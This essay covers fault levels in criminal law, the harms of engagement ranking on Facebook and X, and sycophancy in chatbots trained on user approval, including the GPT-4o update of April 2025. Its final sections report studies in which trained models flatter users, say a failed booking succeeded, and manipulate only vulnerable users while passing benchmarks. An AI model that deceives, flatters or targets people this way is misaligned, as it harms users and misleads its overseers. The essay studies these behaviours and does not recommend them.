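Criminal lawyers have long had terms for degrees of fault between intent and accident. The Model Penal Code, a 1962 model statute that many US states have drawn on, reduced nearly eighty legal terms for fault to five levels, according to *Mens Rea* (Latin for "guilty mind"), Foster's 2021 report for the US Congress. The first three examples below come from Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), which discusses a similar set of levels. The other two are adapted from laws that Foster mentions.

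| Mental state | The person's attitude to the harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Acts in order to cause it | An assassin takes a shot from so far away that it will probably miss, and kills the target |
| Knowledge | Is practically certain that it will happen | Someone blows up an aircraft for the insurance money, knowing that the passengers will die |
| Recklessness | Consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it | A hunter fires at whatever comes out of the bushes, unsure whether it is a person, and kills someone |
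| Negligence | Is unaware of such a risk but should be aware of it | A factory breaks a pollution limit because its operator missed a risk that a reasonable operator would have noticed |
| Strict liability | Makes no difference | The law forbids killing house pigeons, whether or not people recognize them, and someone shoots one that they took for a wild bird |

English courts can treat the deaths of passengers as murder even if the bomber would have been just as happy had they all survived. In a 2021 US Supreme Court case, Justice Elena Kagan drew the line between knowledge and recklessness. She reasoned that reckless and negligent people show too little concern about a risk, while people who act with purpose or knowledge make "a deliberate choice with full awareness of consequent harm" (American Law Institute, 2021).

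The ladder settles part of the argument between Krueger and Byrnes. Byrnes's distinction still holds, as the line between purpose and the other levels. Krueger's "known side-effect" is knowledge if the harm was practically certain and recklessness if it was only a serious risk. "They should have known better", also from the post, describes negligence. Bob only suspects what will happen, so he is at most reckless.

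A company that learns what its feed does to people also becomes more culpable, much as it moves from Type 3 to Type 4 in Critch and Russell's tree. It can't reliably protect itself by refusing to look. Foster explains that, under the doctrine of wilful blindness, people who know enough to avoid direct proof of a fact in effect know it.

The ladder also helps with the problem of hindsight. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that nobody can observe intentions directly, so people can reconstruct them afterwards and describe almost any harm as "unintended". Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. If transformers later caused severe harm, someone who judged only by consequences could call that system misaligned, even though it did what people reasonably wanted at the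 time. Negligence law instead judges an act by what was knowable in advance, so the dates of a company's internal tests and complaints are very important when judging a deployed optimizer.

The Code measures recklessness against what a law-abiding person would do in the same situation. If all of Bob's competitors are buying strategy systems, his purchase may not seem to depart far from that standard. Competitive pressure can therefore make everyone's conduct look more normal while the total risk grows.

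Automation creates another problem by repeating small risks. If a system makes *n* independent decisions, each with probability *p* of seriously harming someone, the chance of at least one harm is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.5% and a thousand decisions, that chance is more than 99%. Ashton raises this as a problem for any fixed threshold of acceptable risk. It also makes recklessness harder to distinguish from knowledge, because a deployer who takes a small risk with each person is practically certain to harm someone.

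Bensinger objected to language about recklessness for a more practical reason. A researcher who hears about "recklessness risk" may not feel reckless and may conclude that the warning is for somebody else. Calling it negligence partly answers this, because people can be negligent without feeling negligent. But Bensinger also worried that talking about the developer's psychology distracts from the properties of the AI, and this objection seems right. Two companies may run identical feeds, one knowing about the harm and the other negligently unaware of it. The feeds probably need the same repair, even though the companies deserve different amounts of blame.

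### When the fault is spread over many people

The ladder works best when one person both knows about the harm and causes it. The problem of many hands can arise within a single company when, for example, one analyst knows that a new ranking rule keeps teenagers up at night, another knows how badly the lost sleep affects them, and a manager who knows neither approves the rule.

US federal law normally attributes to a corporation the mental state of an employee who committed the offence within their authority and at least partly for the company's benefit. In this case, no single employee knows all the relevant facts. Foster reports that at least one federal appeals court has been willing to combine what different employees know, but other courts doubt this approach. The Model Penal Code is stricter and, for most crimes, requires that the board or a senior manager took part in the offence,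 authorized it or recklessly tolerated it. Critics object that senior people in a large company often know little about its daily work.

Software that learned its harmful behaviour itself may pose a further problem, which the philosopher Andreas Matthias named the "responsibility gap" in 2004. As *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes this problem, when a machine acts in ways its manufacturer cannot foresee, society must either ban it or accept that nobody is responsible for what it does.

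Ashton describes a legal version of the gap, in which an algorithm learns, without anyone's instruction, to do something that would be a crime if a person did it with a guilty mind. The owner did not intend this and is not an accessory either, because that requires someone else to have committed a crime, and an algorithm can't commit one. Ashton hopes that investigators could look for intent in the algorithm, whose predictions should be easier to inspect than a human mind. However, some learning algorithms choose actions without explicitly predicting the results, so they may contain no foresight for investigators to find.

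Matthias's responsibility gap is probably narrower for a feed or a pricing program than for a machine that surprises everyone once. The owner of the feed or program may be unable to predict a particular ranking or price, but can watch the overall effects for months. An owner who still doesn't know about those effects after that starts to look negligent.

In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) distinguish this kind of gap, where the agent is not a moral agent, from one where a group decides and no single member is responsible. In their mathematical model of group decisions, an agent is responsible for an outcome if, at some point, they had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did.

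One example is the launch of a nuclear missile. The president must authorize it, and then two officers must turn their keys at the same time. If the missile is launched, all three are responsible, because any of them could have stopped it. If the country is under attack and the missile isn't launched, nobody is responsible, because nobody could have guaranteed a launch alone.

In another example, a dean can decide a question or hand it to a committee of three, which votes by majority. No committee member is individually responsible for the result, because none of them can guarantee either outcome. The dean is responsible even when the committee decides, because the dean could have settled the question alone. Naumov and Tao prove that, for yes-or-no decisions with full information, a process avoids responsibility gaps only if every possible course of events includes a point where one agent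 could have secured either outcome.

A company that leaves its ranking to an algorithm and users' clicks looks rather like the dean, if it could have ranked posts another way. The owners in a two-station petrol market are more like the officers with the keys. Either owner could have kept margins down by not adopting the software, so both are responsible by this test. In a larger market, prices might stay high no matter which seller stopped using the software, and then no seller would be responsible. That harm would count as structural under Shah and colleagues' summary, for the same reason.

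However, being able to prevent a harm is not enough for blame. Naumov and Tao consider someone who draws one of two straws without knowing which is short. The person could have drawn the other straw, but it seems wrong to blame them for the result. A station owner who had no idea that joint adoption would raise margins has a similar defence.

Closing every gap of this kind would also have a drawback, because somebody would need the power to decide alone. Committees and competitive markets exist partly to stop anyone from having that power.

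The ladder of mental states deals mainly with culpability, but *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing groups of autonomous AI agents, also lists gaps in moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Active responsibility is roughly people's willingness to prevent harm. Good records of what each agent did, which *AUDITA* is meant to provide, could help with both culpability and public accountability. Ordinary people may be less troubled by shared fault than the theory suggests. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) cites evidence that they spread responsibility across the humans and AI systems involved.

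Strict liability requires no proof of a guilty mind. US courts accept it for some regulatory offences, and Foster reports that they consider how severe the penalty is and how easily the defendant could have found out the facts. Critics say it punishes people without fair warning, while opponents of a general requirement for a guilty mind fear that corporate wrongdoers would escape. Even under strict liability, lawmakers have to decide whom to hold liable, which is much easier when one company runs a feed than when a price or a crash depends on many firms' programs.

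## How engagement ranking produces harm

A feed's ranking system repeats the same few steps whenever someone opens the app.

### From candidate posts to a sorted feed

1. *Candidates.* The system collects posts that it could show to this person. On X, formerly Twitter, some come from accounts they follow and some from accounts they don't.
2. *Predictions.* A model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely the person is to take each of several actions on each post, such as liking it or replying to it.
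3. *Scores.* The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results.
4. *Sorting.* The posts with the highest scores go to the top of the feed.
5. *Retraining.* The company records what the person does next and uses the record to update the model.

According to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement in April 2023. They included retweeting, replying, watching an embedded video and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. With *n* kinds of engagement, a post's score is

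score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

where each *p* is the predicted probability of one action and each *w* is the number of points the company gives that action.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose post A is a friend's holiday photo and post B insults the voters of one political party.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment counts as 1 like | Score if a comment counts as 15 likes |
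|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1% | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| B | 4% | 3% | 0.07 | 0.49 |

The photo ranks first when likes and comments have equal weight, and the insult ranks first once a comment is worth more than three likes. The predictions are the same in both cases and may be perfectly accurate, so any harm comes from the weight a person chose, and a better model wouldn't remove it. The weight also treats all comments alike, whether the commenter was delighted or furious.

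Retraining can then reinforce the choice. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a common hypothesis that people engage with posts that match their politics, and the system treats this as a good sign and shows them more of the same. The evidence for this loop is mixed, but the data are one-sided because the company can't observe how people would have reacted to posts it ranked too low for them to see.

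### Facebook's 2018 weights

Facebook said it made its best-known change to its ranking weights for its users' well-being. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would favour interaction with friends and family over passive viewing, which research suggested was worse for people. He expected users to spend less time on Facebook as a result. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported a less public motive, based on internal documents reviewed for the *Wall Street Journal*. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and the company feared that users might eventually leave.

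Facebook called its new objective "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and measured it in points. A like earned one point. An emoji reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the total according to whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers. With 30 points for a comment, post B would score 0.94 and post A 0.40.

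It is unclear how much research went into these numbers. According to an internal note from December 2017 reported by CNN, Facebook had put the first version together in just over a month. Staff had asked how to use "rigorous research and science" to weigh a like against a comment. A spokeswoman told CNN that a significant amount of research led to MSI and that Facebook tested several versions before launch. She also denied that it was a "sea change", saying the old system already counted likes, comments and shares. Emoji reactions, including the angry one, got five points because Facebook took them as a sign of a stronger emotional impression, according to Nieman Lab (2021).

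The change mostly worked by Facebook's own measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that people spent less time on the site, as Zuckerberg had predicted. But the fall in comments had slowed, and the number of daily users had mostly improved. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users that summer, many felt their feeds had got worse. In internal memos, employees blamed the heavy weight given to reshares, because misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among them.

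Publishers and political parties adapted their posts to the ranking weights. Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were going viral, which gave publishers a reason to make more of them. One example was BuzzFeed's own list of things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying", which drew 16,000 comments, many of them arguments about race. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that they tried to attack their opponents less harshly, but "you use what works".

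This resembles the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, except that nobody had to cheat. The parties wrote posts that people really did comment on.

Some of this testimony is self-serving. BuzzFeed's business depended on going viral, and a party that has turned nasty has a motive to blame an algorithm. Outside measurements don't settle whether the ranking change was responsible either. One research firm found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43%, but that was over the 15 months after violent clashes about Catalan separatism, which could explain the rise on their own. The tracking company NewsWhip found divisive topics and angry reactions prominent on Facebook about 14 months after the change, but Nieman Lab cautioned that such content might have risen anyway. Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone likewise said that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before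 the company existed.

The best evidence that the weights mattered comes from Facebook's attempts to change them. Its data scientists had singled out "downstream MSI", a boost for posts that the system predicted people would share or comment on further down a chain of reshares. In early tests, lowering this boost for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook adopted the change for those subjects in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed extending it to make the feed healthier. According to Stepanov's memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". He had introduced MSI two years earlier to stand for well-being.

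Facebook did eventually cut the weight of angry reactions to zero, after its research in 2018 had linked them to misinformation and low-quality news, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*. In August 2021 the company announced it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that for sensitive subjects like politics the downsides of engagement measures outweighed the benefits.

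*Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) found that later changes made news less visible, especially news from low-quality sources. When Facebook reversed course in 2025, reactions to news rose again, most of all for low-quality sources, so the company can evidently increase or reduce the visibility of this kind of content.

### Clicks and considered preferences

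A company that cared only about its users' welfare could still choose the wrong posts. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and kindly refills it. The guest may have wanted the host to take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would probably have welcomed the refill.

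Their model divides each user into two decision-makers. *System 1* is impulsive and moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it. *System 2* thinks ahead, and its preferences count as what the user really wants. It decides whether to open the app at all, but it can close the app only when system 1 isn't interested in continuing. Four quantities describe the situation:

- *v* is the average value of an item to system 2, for as long as system 2 is still interested.
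- *W* is the value of whatever the user could be doing instead.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- *p* is the probability that an item hooks system 1. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A session has two phases. System 2 stays interested for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. After that the user gets nothing from the app but keeps scrolling until an item fails to hook system 1, which takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average and costs *W* each time. The expected session length *T* and net benefit *S* are therefore

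*T* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

*S* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If *S* would be negative, system 2 never opens the app, and both quantities are zero. The next table uses invented values, with *v* = 1.5, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.9, and changes only the moreishness.

| Moreishness *p* | Items viewed *T* | Net benefit *S* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
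| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The company observes only the number of items viewed, which rises by half as the user's benefit disappears. Then the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximizes engagement always leaves the user with no net benefit.

Engagement is sometimes a better guide. If the company instead raises *q*, by finding posts that hold system 2's interest for longer, people stay longer and benefit more. Posts can also become more moreish and more valuable together, so that engagement and benefit both rise for a while before they diverge. Session length goes up in all of these cases, so an ordinary test of two versions of a feed can't distinguish them.

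This theoretical model probably understates the harm feeds do to users, because it assumes that System 2 accurately predicts its own weakness and stays away whenever a visit isn't worthwhile. Under that assumption, the app can waste a user's time but can't, on average, leave them worse off than if they had never opened it. Real people may predict their own weakness less accurately. The model also omits effects on anyone other than the user, such as when a feed satisfies its readers by making them hate their neighbours.

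### Asking Twitter users what they wanted

To test for this gap, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023 and collected the first ten tweets the ranking system would have shown each of them, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. The chronological list already reflected whom people had chosen to follow, so differences between the lists would come from the ranking.

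The ranked tweets were angrier than the chronological ones by 0.47 standard deviations, using the standard deviation of the chronological tweets. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each. After reading them, people felt somewhat worse about those opponents (0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own side. They also reported feeling happier, angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had predicted the increase in happiness but expected the other three emotions to decrease, on the theory that pleasant feelings bring people back.

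Overall, people wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site, so what people engaged with differed from what they said they wanted, at least for politics.

Letting people choose what they see might not fix this entirely. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted each person's twenty or so tweets by what that person said they wanted, the feed became less angry and less partisan, mostly because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. With so few tweets per person to choose from, the study couldn't show whether people would have welcomed civil posts from their opponents.

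The audit measured reactions to single tweets on one occasion, so it doesn't show whether any changes in opinion lasted beyond the survey. Its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

### Experiments on people's feeds

To find out whether feeds have lasting effects, researchers have to change users' feeds and wait. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, let outside academics do this with consenting users during the 2020 US election campaign. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly gave some users a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December, while the others kept their usual feed.

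The users with chronological feeds spent much less time on both platforms. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that on Facebook, their exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half, but the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. They saw less from both politically like-minded sources (48.1% against 53.7%) and sources on the other side (18.7% against 20.7%). After three months, they did not differ significantly from the control group in how much they knew about the election, how much they took part in politics, or how polarized they were, either in their views on issues or in their hostility towards the opposing party (*affective polarization*).

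Two related experiments also found no significant change in polarization. One removed all reshared posts, which Facebook's researchers had blamed, and the other cut content from like-minded sources by about a third.

Meta's part in the project has attracted some suspicion. The company could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons and could not censor results, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. One of the centre's directors co-led the project, so this is the academics' own account. Michael Wagner, the project's appointed observer, thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence, but still called the studies rigorous.

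Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking system around the election to make untrustworthy news less visible. These changes altered the control group's feed during the experiment, which Guess and colleagues did not report. Using a separate dataset, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% while the changes could have had an effect. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, so a good part of that difference may have come from the emergency measures.

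The two figures are based on different definitions of "untrustworthy" and on periods that don't match exactly, so one can't simply subtract one from the other. The criticism also weakens the misinformation finding more than the polarization finding. But it does mean the experiment compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of Facebook's ranking.

The experiment would have another limitation even if Meta had changed nothing. Giving some users a different feed doesn't change the incentives of the people who write the posts. A party that has learned to write angry posts for the ranking system will keep doing so when a small fraction of its readers get a chronological feed, and those readers will see the same posts. Milli and colleagues make a similar point about their own audit. If the harm comes mainly from what publishers and politicians learn to produce, such experiments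 will miss most of it.

Piccardi and colleagues took a narrower approach and moved only the posts that seemed likely to polarize. Their browser extension re-sorted people's feeds on X in real time, without the company's involvement. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship, and flagged posts with at least four of them. It flagged about a tenth of what participants normally saw. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 people completed the experiment, which consisted of three days of ordinary use followed by a week of altered feeds.

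One group saw 91% fewer flagged posts than its control group, and at the end its members felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100. Another group saw 23% more flagged posts and felt 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift with roughly three years of change in American polarization, though each is only about two points on the scale. People who saw fewer of the posts also reported less anger and sadness while they scrolled. That effect had disappeared by the final survey, and nobody knows how long the warmer feelings lasted.

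This is consistent with the results from 2020. A chronological feed changes many things at once, and it might do some good by showing fewer insults and some harm by showing more misinformation. Piccardi and colleagues also tested the effect of hostile posts, not of ranking by engagement. In their data, political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones. Ranking by engagement may therefore spread hostility partly by promoting political posts in general.

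Their 2024 preprint found no significant effect on how long people used X or how often they liked and shared posts, and suggests that companies could adopt the method at little cost. The experiment was probably too small to establish that the cost would be low. People shown more hostile posts reshared at about twice the rate of their control group (1.07% against 0.52%), and even this difference was not statistically significant, though a company with billions of users would notice a far smaller one.

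*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment on ranking as a whole. In the summer of 2023, when X let people choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 US users to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Some participants therefore switched the ranking on, others switched it off, and the rest kept the feed they already used.

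Participants who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one used X more, and their opinions moved to the right. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican policy priorities and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Those who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one showed no comparable change in the other direction. A small sample can't explain the lack of change, because about three times as many participants started with the ranked feed as with the chronological one. Neither switch had a significant effect on affective polarization or party loyalty.

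Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation is that ranking changes whom people follow. The ranked feed contained 58% fewer posts from news organizations and 27% more from political activists than the chronological feed. People who switched the ranking on began to follow conservative activists, whose posts they will still see if they later return to a chronological feed. This could also explain why turning the ranking off did so little in 2020, when Facebook's users had already spent years with it. However, people who had originally chosen a chronological feed may differ from everyone else in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as how much they like to be in control.

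The effects on opinion were between 0.08 and 0.12 standard deviations. In PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, co-author Philine Widmer called them small by convention but pointed out that they appeared after only seven weeks. A political shift, whether to the right as here or to the left, is not a harm in itself. This one also may not have come from maximizing engagement, because the experiment tested X's system as the company built it, including any preferences of its owner. But the experiment does show that a ranking system can change people's political opinions, and that switching it off may not reverse the change.

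### Adolescents' mental health

The dispute over teenagers is harder to settle, partly because these experiments did not study them. The Twitter audit, the 2020 experiments and the reranking study included only adults, and participants in the 2023 experiment on X averaged about 50 years old.

In 2026, courts returned verdicts against Meta and YouTube over social media addiction. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that the science doesn't support them. It is an opinion piece by Mike Masnick, who also opposes the verdicts on legal grounds, but it quotes at length from Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University who studies technology's effects on young people.

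Nesi describes a division among researchers over whether compulsive use of social media is an addiction. Some argue that it shares enough features with addiction, such as loss of control, withdrawal-like symptoms, and continued use despite harm, to justify the diagnosis. Others reply that the evidence for true dependency is weak because it relies on self-reports and other researchers haven't replicated it. They add that many heavy users show no clinical impairment unless they already had other problems. Nesi thinks "addiction" may be the right word for a small number of people who can't stop despite significant impairment, but not for the vast majority, including most children.

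Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that social media makes people less happy. Participants induced to stay off it seemed no less happy than before, and some seemed happier. But those experiments tested the use of social media as a whole. A teenager can lose sleep to messages from friends, or feel inadequate beside classmates' photos, without any ranking system. Gauthier and colleagues tested ranking itself and found that switching it on or off had no significant effect on adults' well-being.

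An average effect near zero is compatible with serious harm to a few people. Suppose a feed lowers the well-being of one teenager in fifty by half a standard deviation and doesn't affect the others. The average would fall by only 0.01 standard deviations. Even with thousands of participants, Gauthier and colleagues couldn't distinguish an estimated fall of 0.03 from no effect.

If Nesi is right, research on averages will tend to miss the people who most need help. Nesi also thinks that calling every young user an addict would make it harder to hold companies responsible, because it would shift attention from the product's design to the diagnosis of individuals. Companies can look for the small group at risk more easily than outside researchers can, because they can see who is still scrolling at three in the morning. But as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, they could not tell from the logs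 alone which of those people wish they could stop.

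## How chatbots trained on user approval produce harm

A chatbot company can ask users whether they liked an answer. Their approval is only a proxy for the answer's quality, though it seems a better one than how long they stayed. People sometimes like an answer because it agrees with them, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to agree when it shouldn't. Researchers use the term *sycophancy* for a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its users too much.

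### From ratings to a reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a model that has already learned from a large amount of data, and trains it to imitate good answers written by people or by other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores depend on, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

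Developers can learn what people like from paid raters, or from users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down or choose between two answers. People can't rate every answer a chatbot produces in training, so developers often train a second model to predict the ratings. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) summarizes a 2024 study by Sharma and others, which found that both human raters and models trained on their choices frequently rated sycophantic answers above truthful corrections.

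Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to spend their savings on opening a café. One answer explains the risks and another praises the plan. Each answer's total reward is the main signal plus the weighted approval signal.

| Answer | Main signal | Approval signal | Total with an approval weight of 0.5 | Total with an approval weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the risks | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.30 |
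| Praises the plan | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.40 |

Once the weight passes 0.75, training favours praise. Similarly, a larger weight on comments in a feed's score can push an insult above a holiday photo. But a chatbot writes the flattery itself, for one reader at a time, while a feed can only rank posts that somebody has already written. Facebook's ranking, for example, rewarded angry posts that publishers and political parties had to supply.

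When Facebook cut the weight of angry reactions to zero, the change applied to the next post its system scored. A chatbot's reward weights, by contrast, act only during training, and their effects are spread across the learned numbers that make up the model. Nobody can tell from those numbers how much the model will flatter users, and changing a reward weight afterwards does nothing until the company trains the model again.

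### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a *New York Times* investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that one user jokingly asked about a plan to open a café serving soggy cereal, and ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. OpenAI described more serious behavior, including "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

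OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A longer account on 2 May said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including changes to the use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

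The update did well on most checks before launch. OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, and the few users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. But the A/B test was very unlikely to reveal sycophancy because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same feedback used in the update's new reward signal. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, and no evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy.

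Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but the company launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users. It later called this "the wrong call". OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel before the launch to discuss the problem of sycophancy. The two accounts are hard to reconcile without seeing the messages.

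By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began to restore an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said that the restored version had "more balanced responses". But according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, this was the March update, which was also sycophantic, and OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. A company can change one weight in a feed without changing the others, but OpenAI had to choose between whole models that differed in both skill and sycophancy.

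### Training on simulated users

OpenAI's update reached everyone, so its worst answers were easy to notice and mock. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval could produce harm that most users would never see.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked to simulated users. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations, and the researchers then trained the model on the highest-rated and lowest-rated ones. They repeated this until the ratings stopped improving. The conversations began from about 128,000 different starting points in four settings.

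| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking tool had failed | Say the booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | A good experience after trying something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks, so that the user was more likely to try it |
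| Politics | Agreement | Agree strongly with even the most extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although outside the advice setting the original model had almost always behaved well. It also appeared in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters.

Not all real users would reward bad advice, so in a second version of the therapy experiment, Williams and colleagues made only some users "gameable", meaning that harmful answers could win their approval. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognize them from their background descriptions. It encouraged them to do harmful things and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

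Training can reward a model for giving harmful answers only to gameable users, however rare they are, as long as the model has some clue to who they are. Let *g* be the share of gameable users, and suppose a harmful answer raises their rating by one point and lowers everyone else's by one point. A model that gives harmful answers to everybody changes its average rating by *g* − (1 − *g*), which is −0.96 when *g* is 2%. If it gives them only to gameable users, the average rises by *g*, or 0.02, and this gain is positive for any *g* above zero. Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer.

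Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, which don't contain the cues that set off the harmful answers, did not detect the targeting. With 2% of users gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved the benchmark scores but did little to stop the behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the data. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about the booking and learned to steer users away from making one, which is harder to detect.

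The users were simulated, partly because an experiment that might encourage real people to take drugs would be unethical. The researchers chose what the simulated users would reward, so the study doesn't show how many real people would reward harmful advice. The results do suggest that a company can't assume its model is harmless just because most users get good advice.

### How current chatbots affect people

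Sycophancy remains common in real products. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. In 2,000 cases where forum users had decided that the poster was in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. Forum users may judge harshly, but they probably aren't wrong in half of these cases.

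The preprint also describes an experiment in which 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The researchers randomly gave each person either a sycophantic version, which endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models did, or one designed not to be sycophantic. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the sycophantic version were about one point more convinced that they had been right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Training a chatbot on their ratings would therefore make it more sycophantic.

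Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reached a less worrying conclusion. In March 2026, 1,510 people each made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They first reported which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking for a few minutes to a chatbot based on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. About 62% of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised supported the person's initial leaning. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they talked to the chatbot than if they decided alone. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had expected the chatbot to move them further apart.

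This may be because even a flattering adviser provides some useful facts, and people who expect flattery can discount it. When the researchers told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, its share of supporting considerations rose to 77% and the convergence almost disappeared. Users also found this version slightly less useful and less enjoyable.

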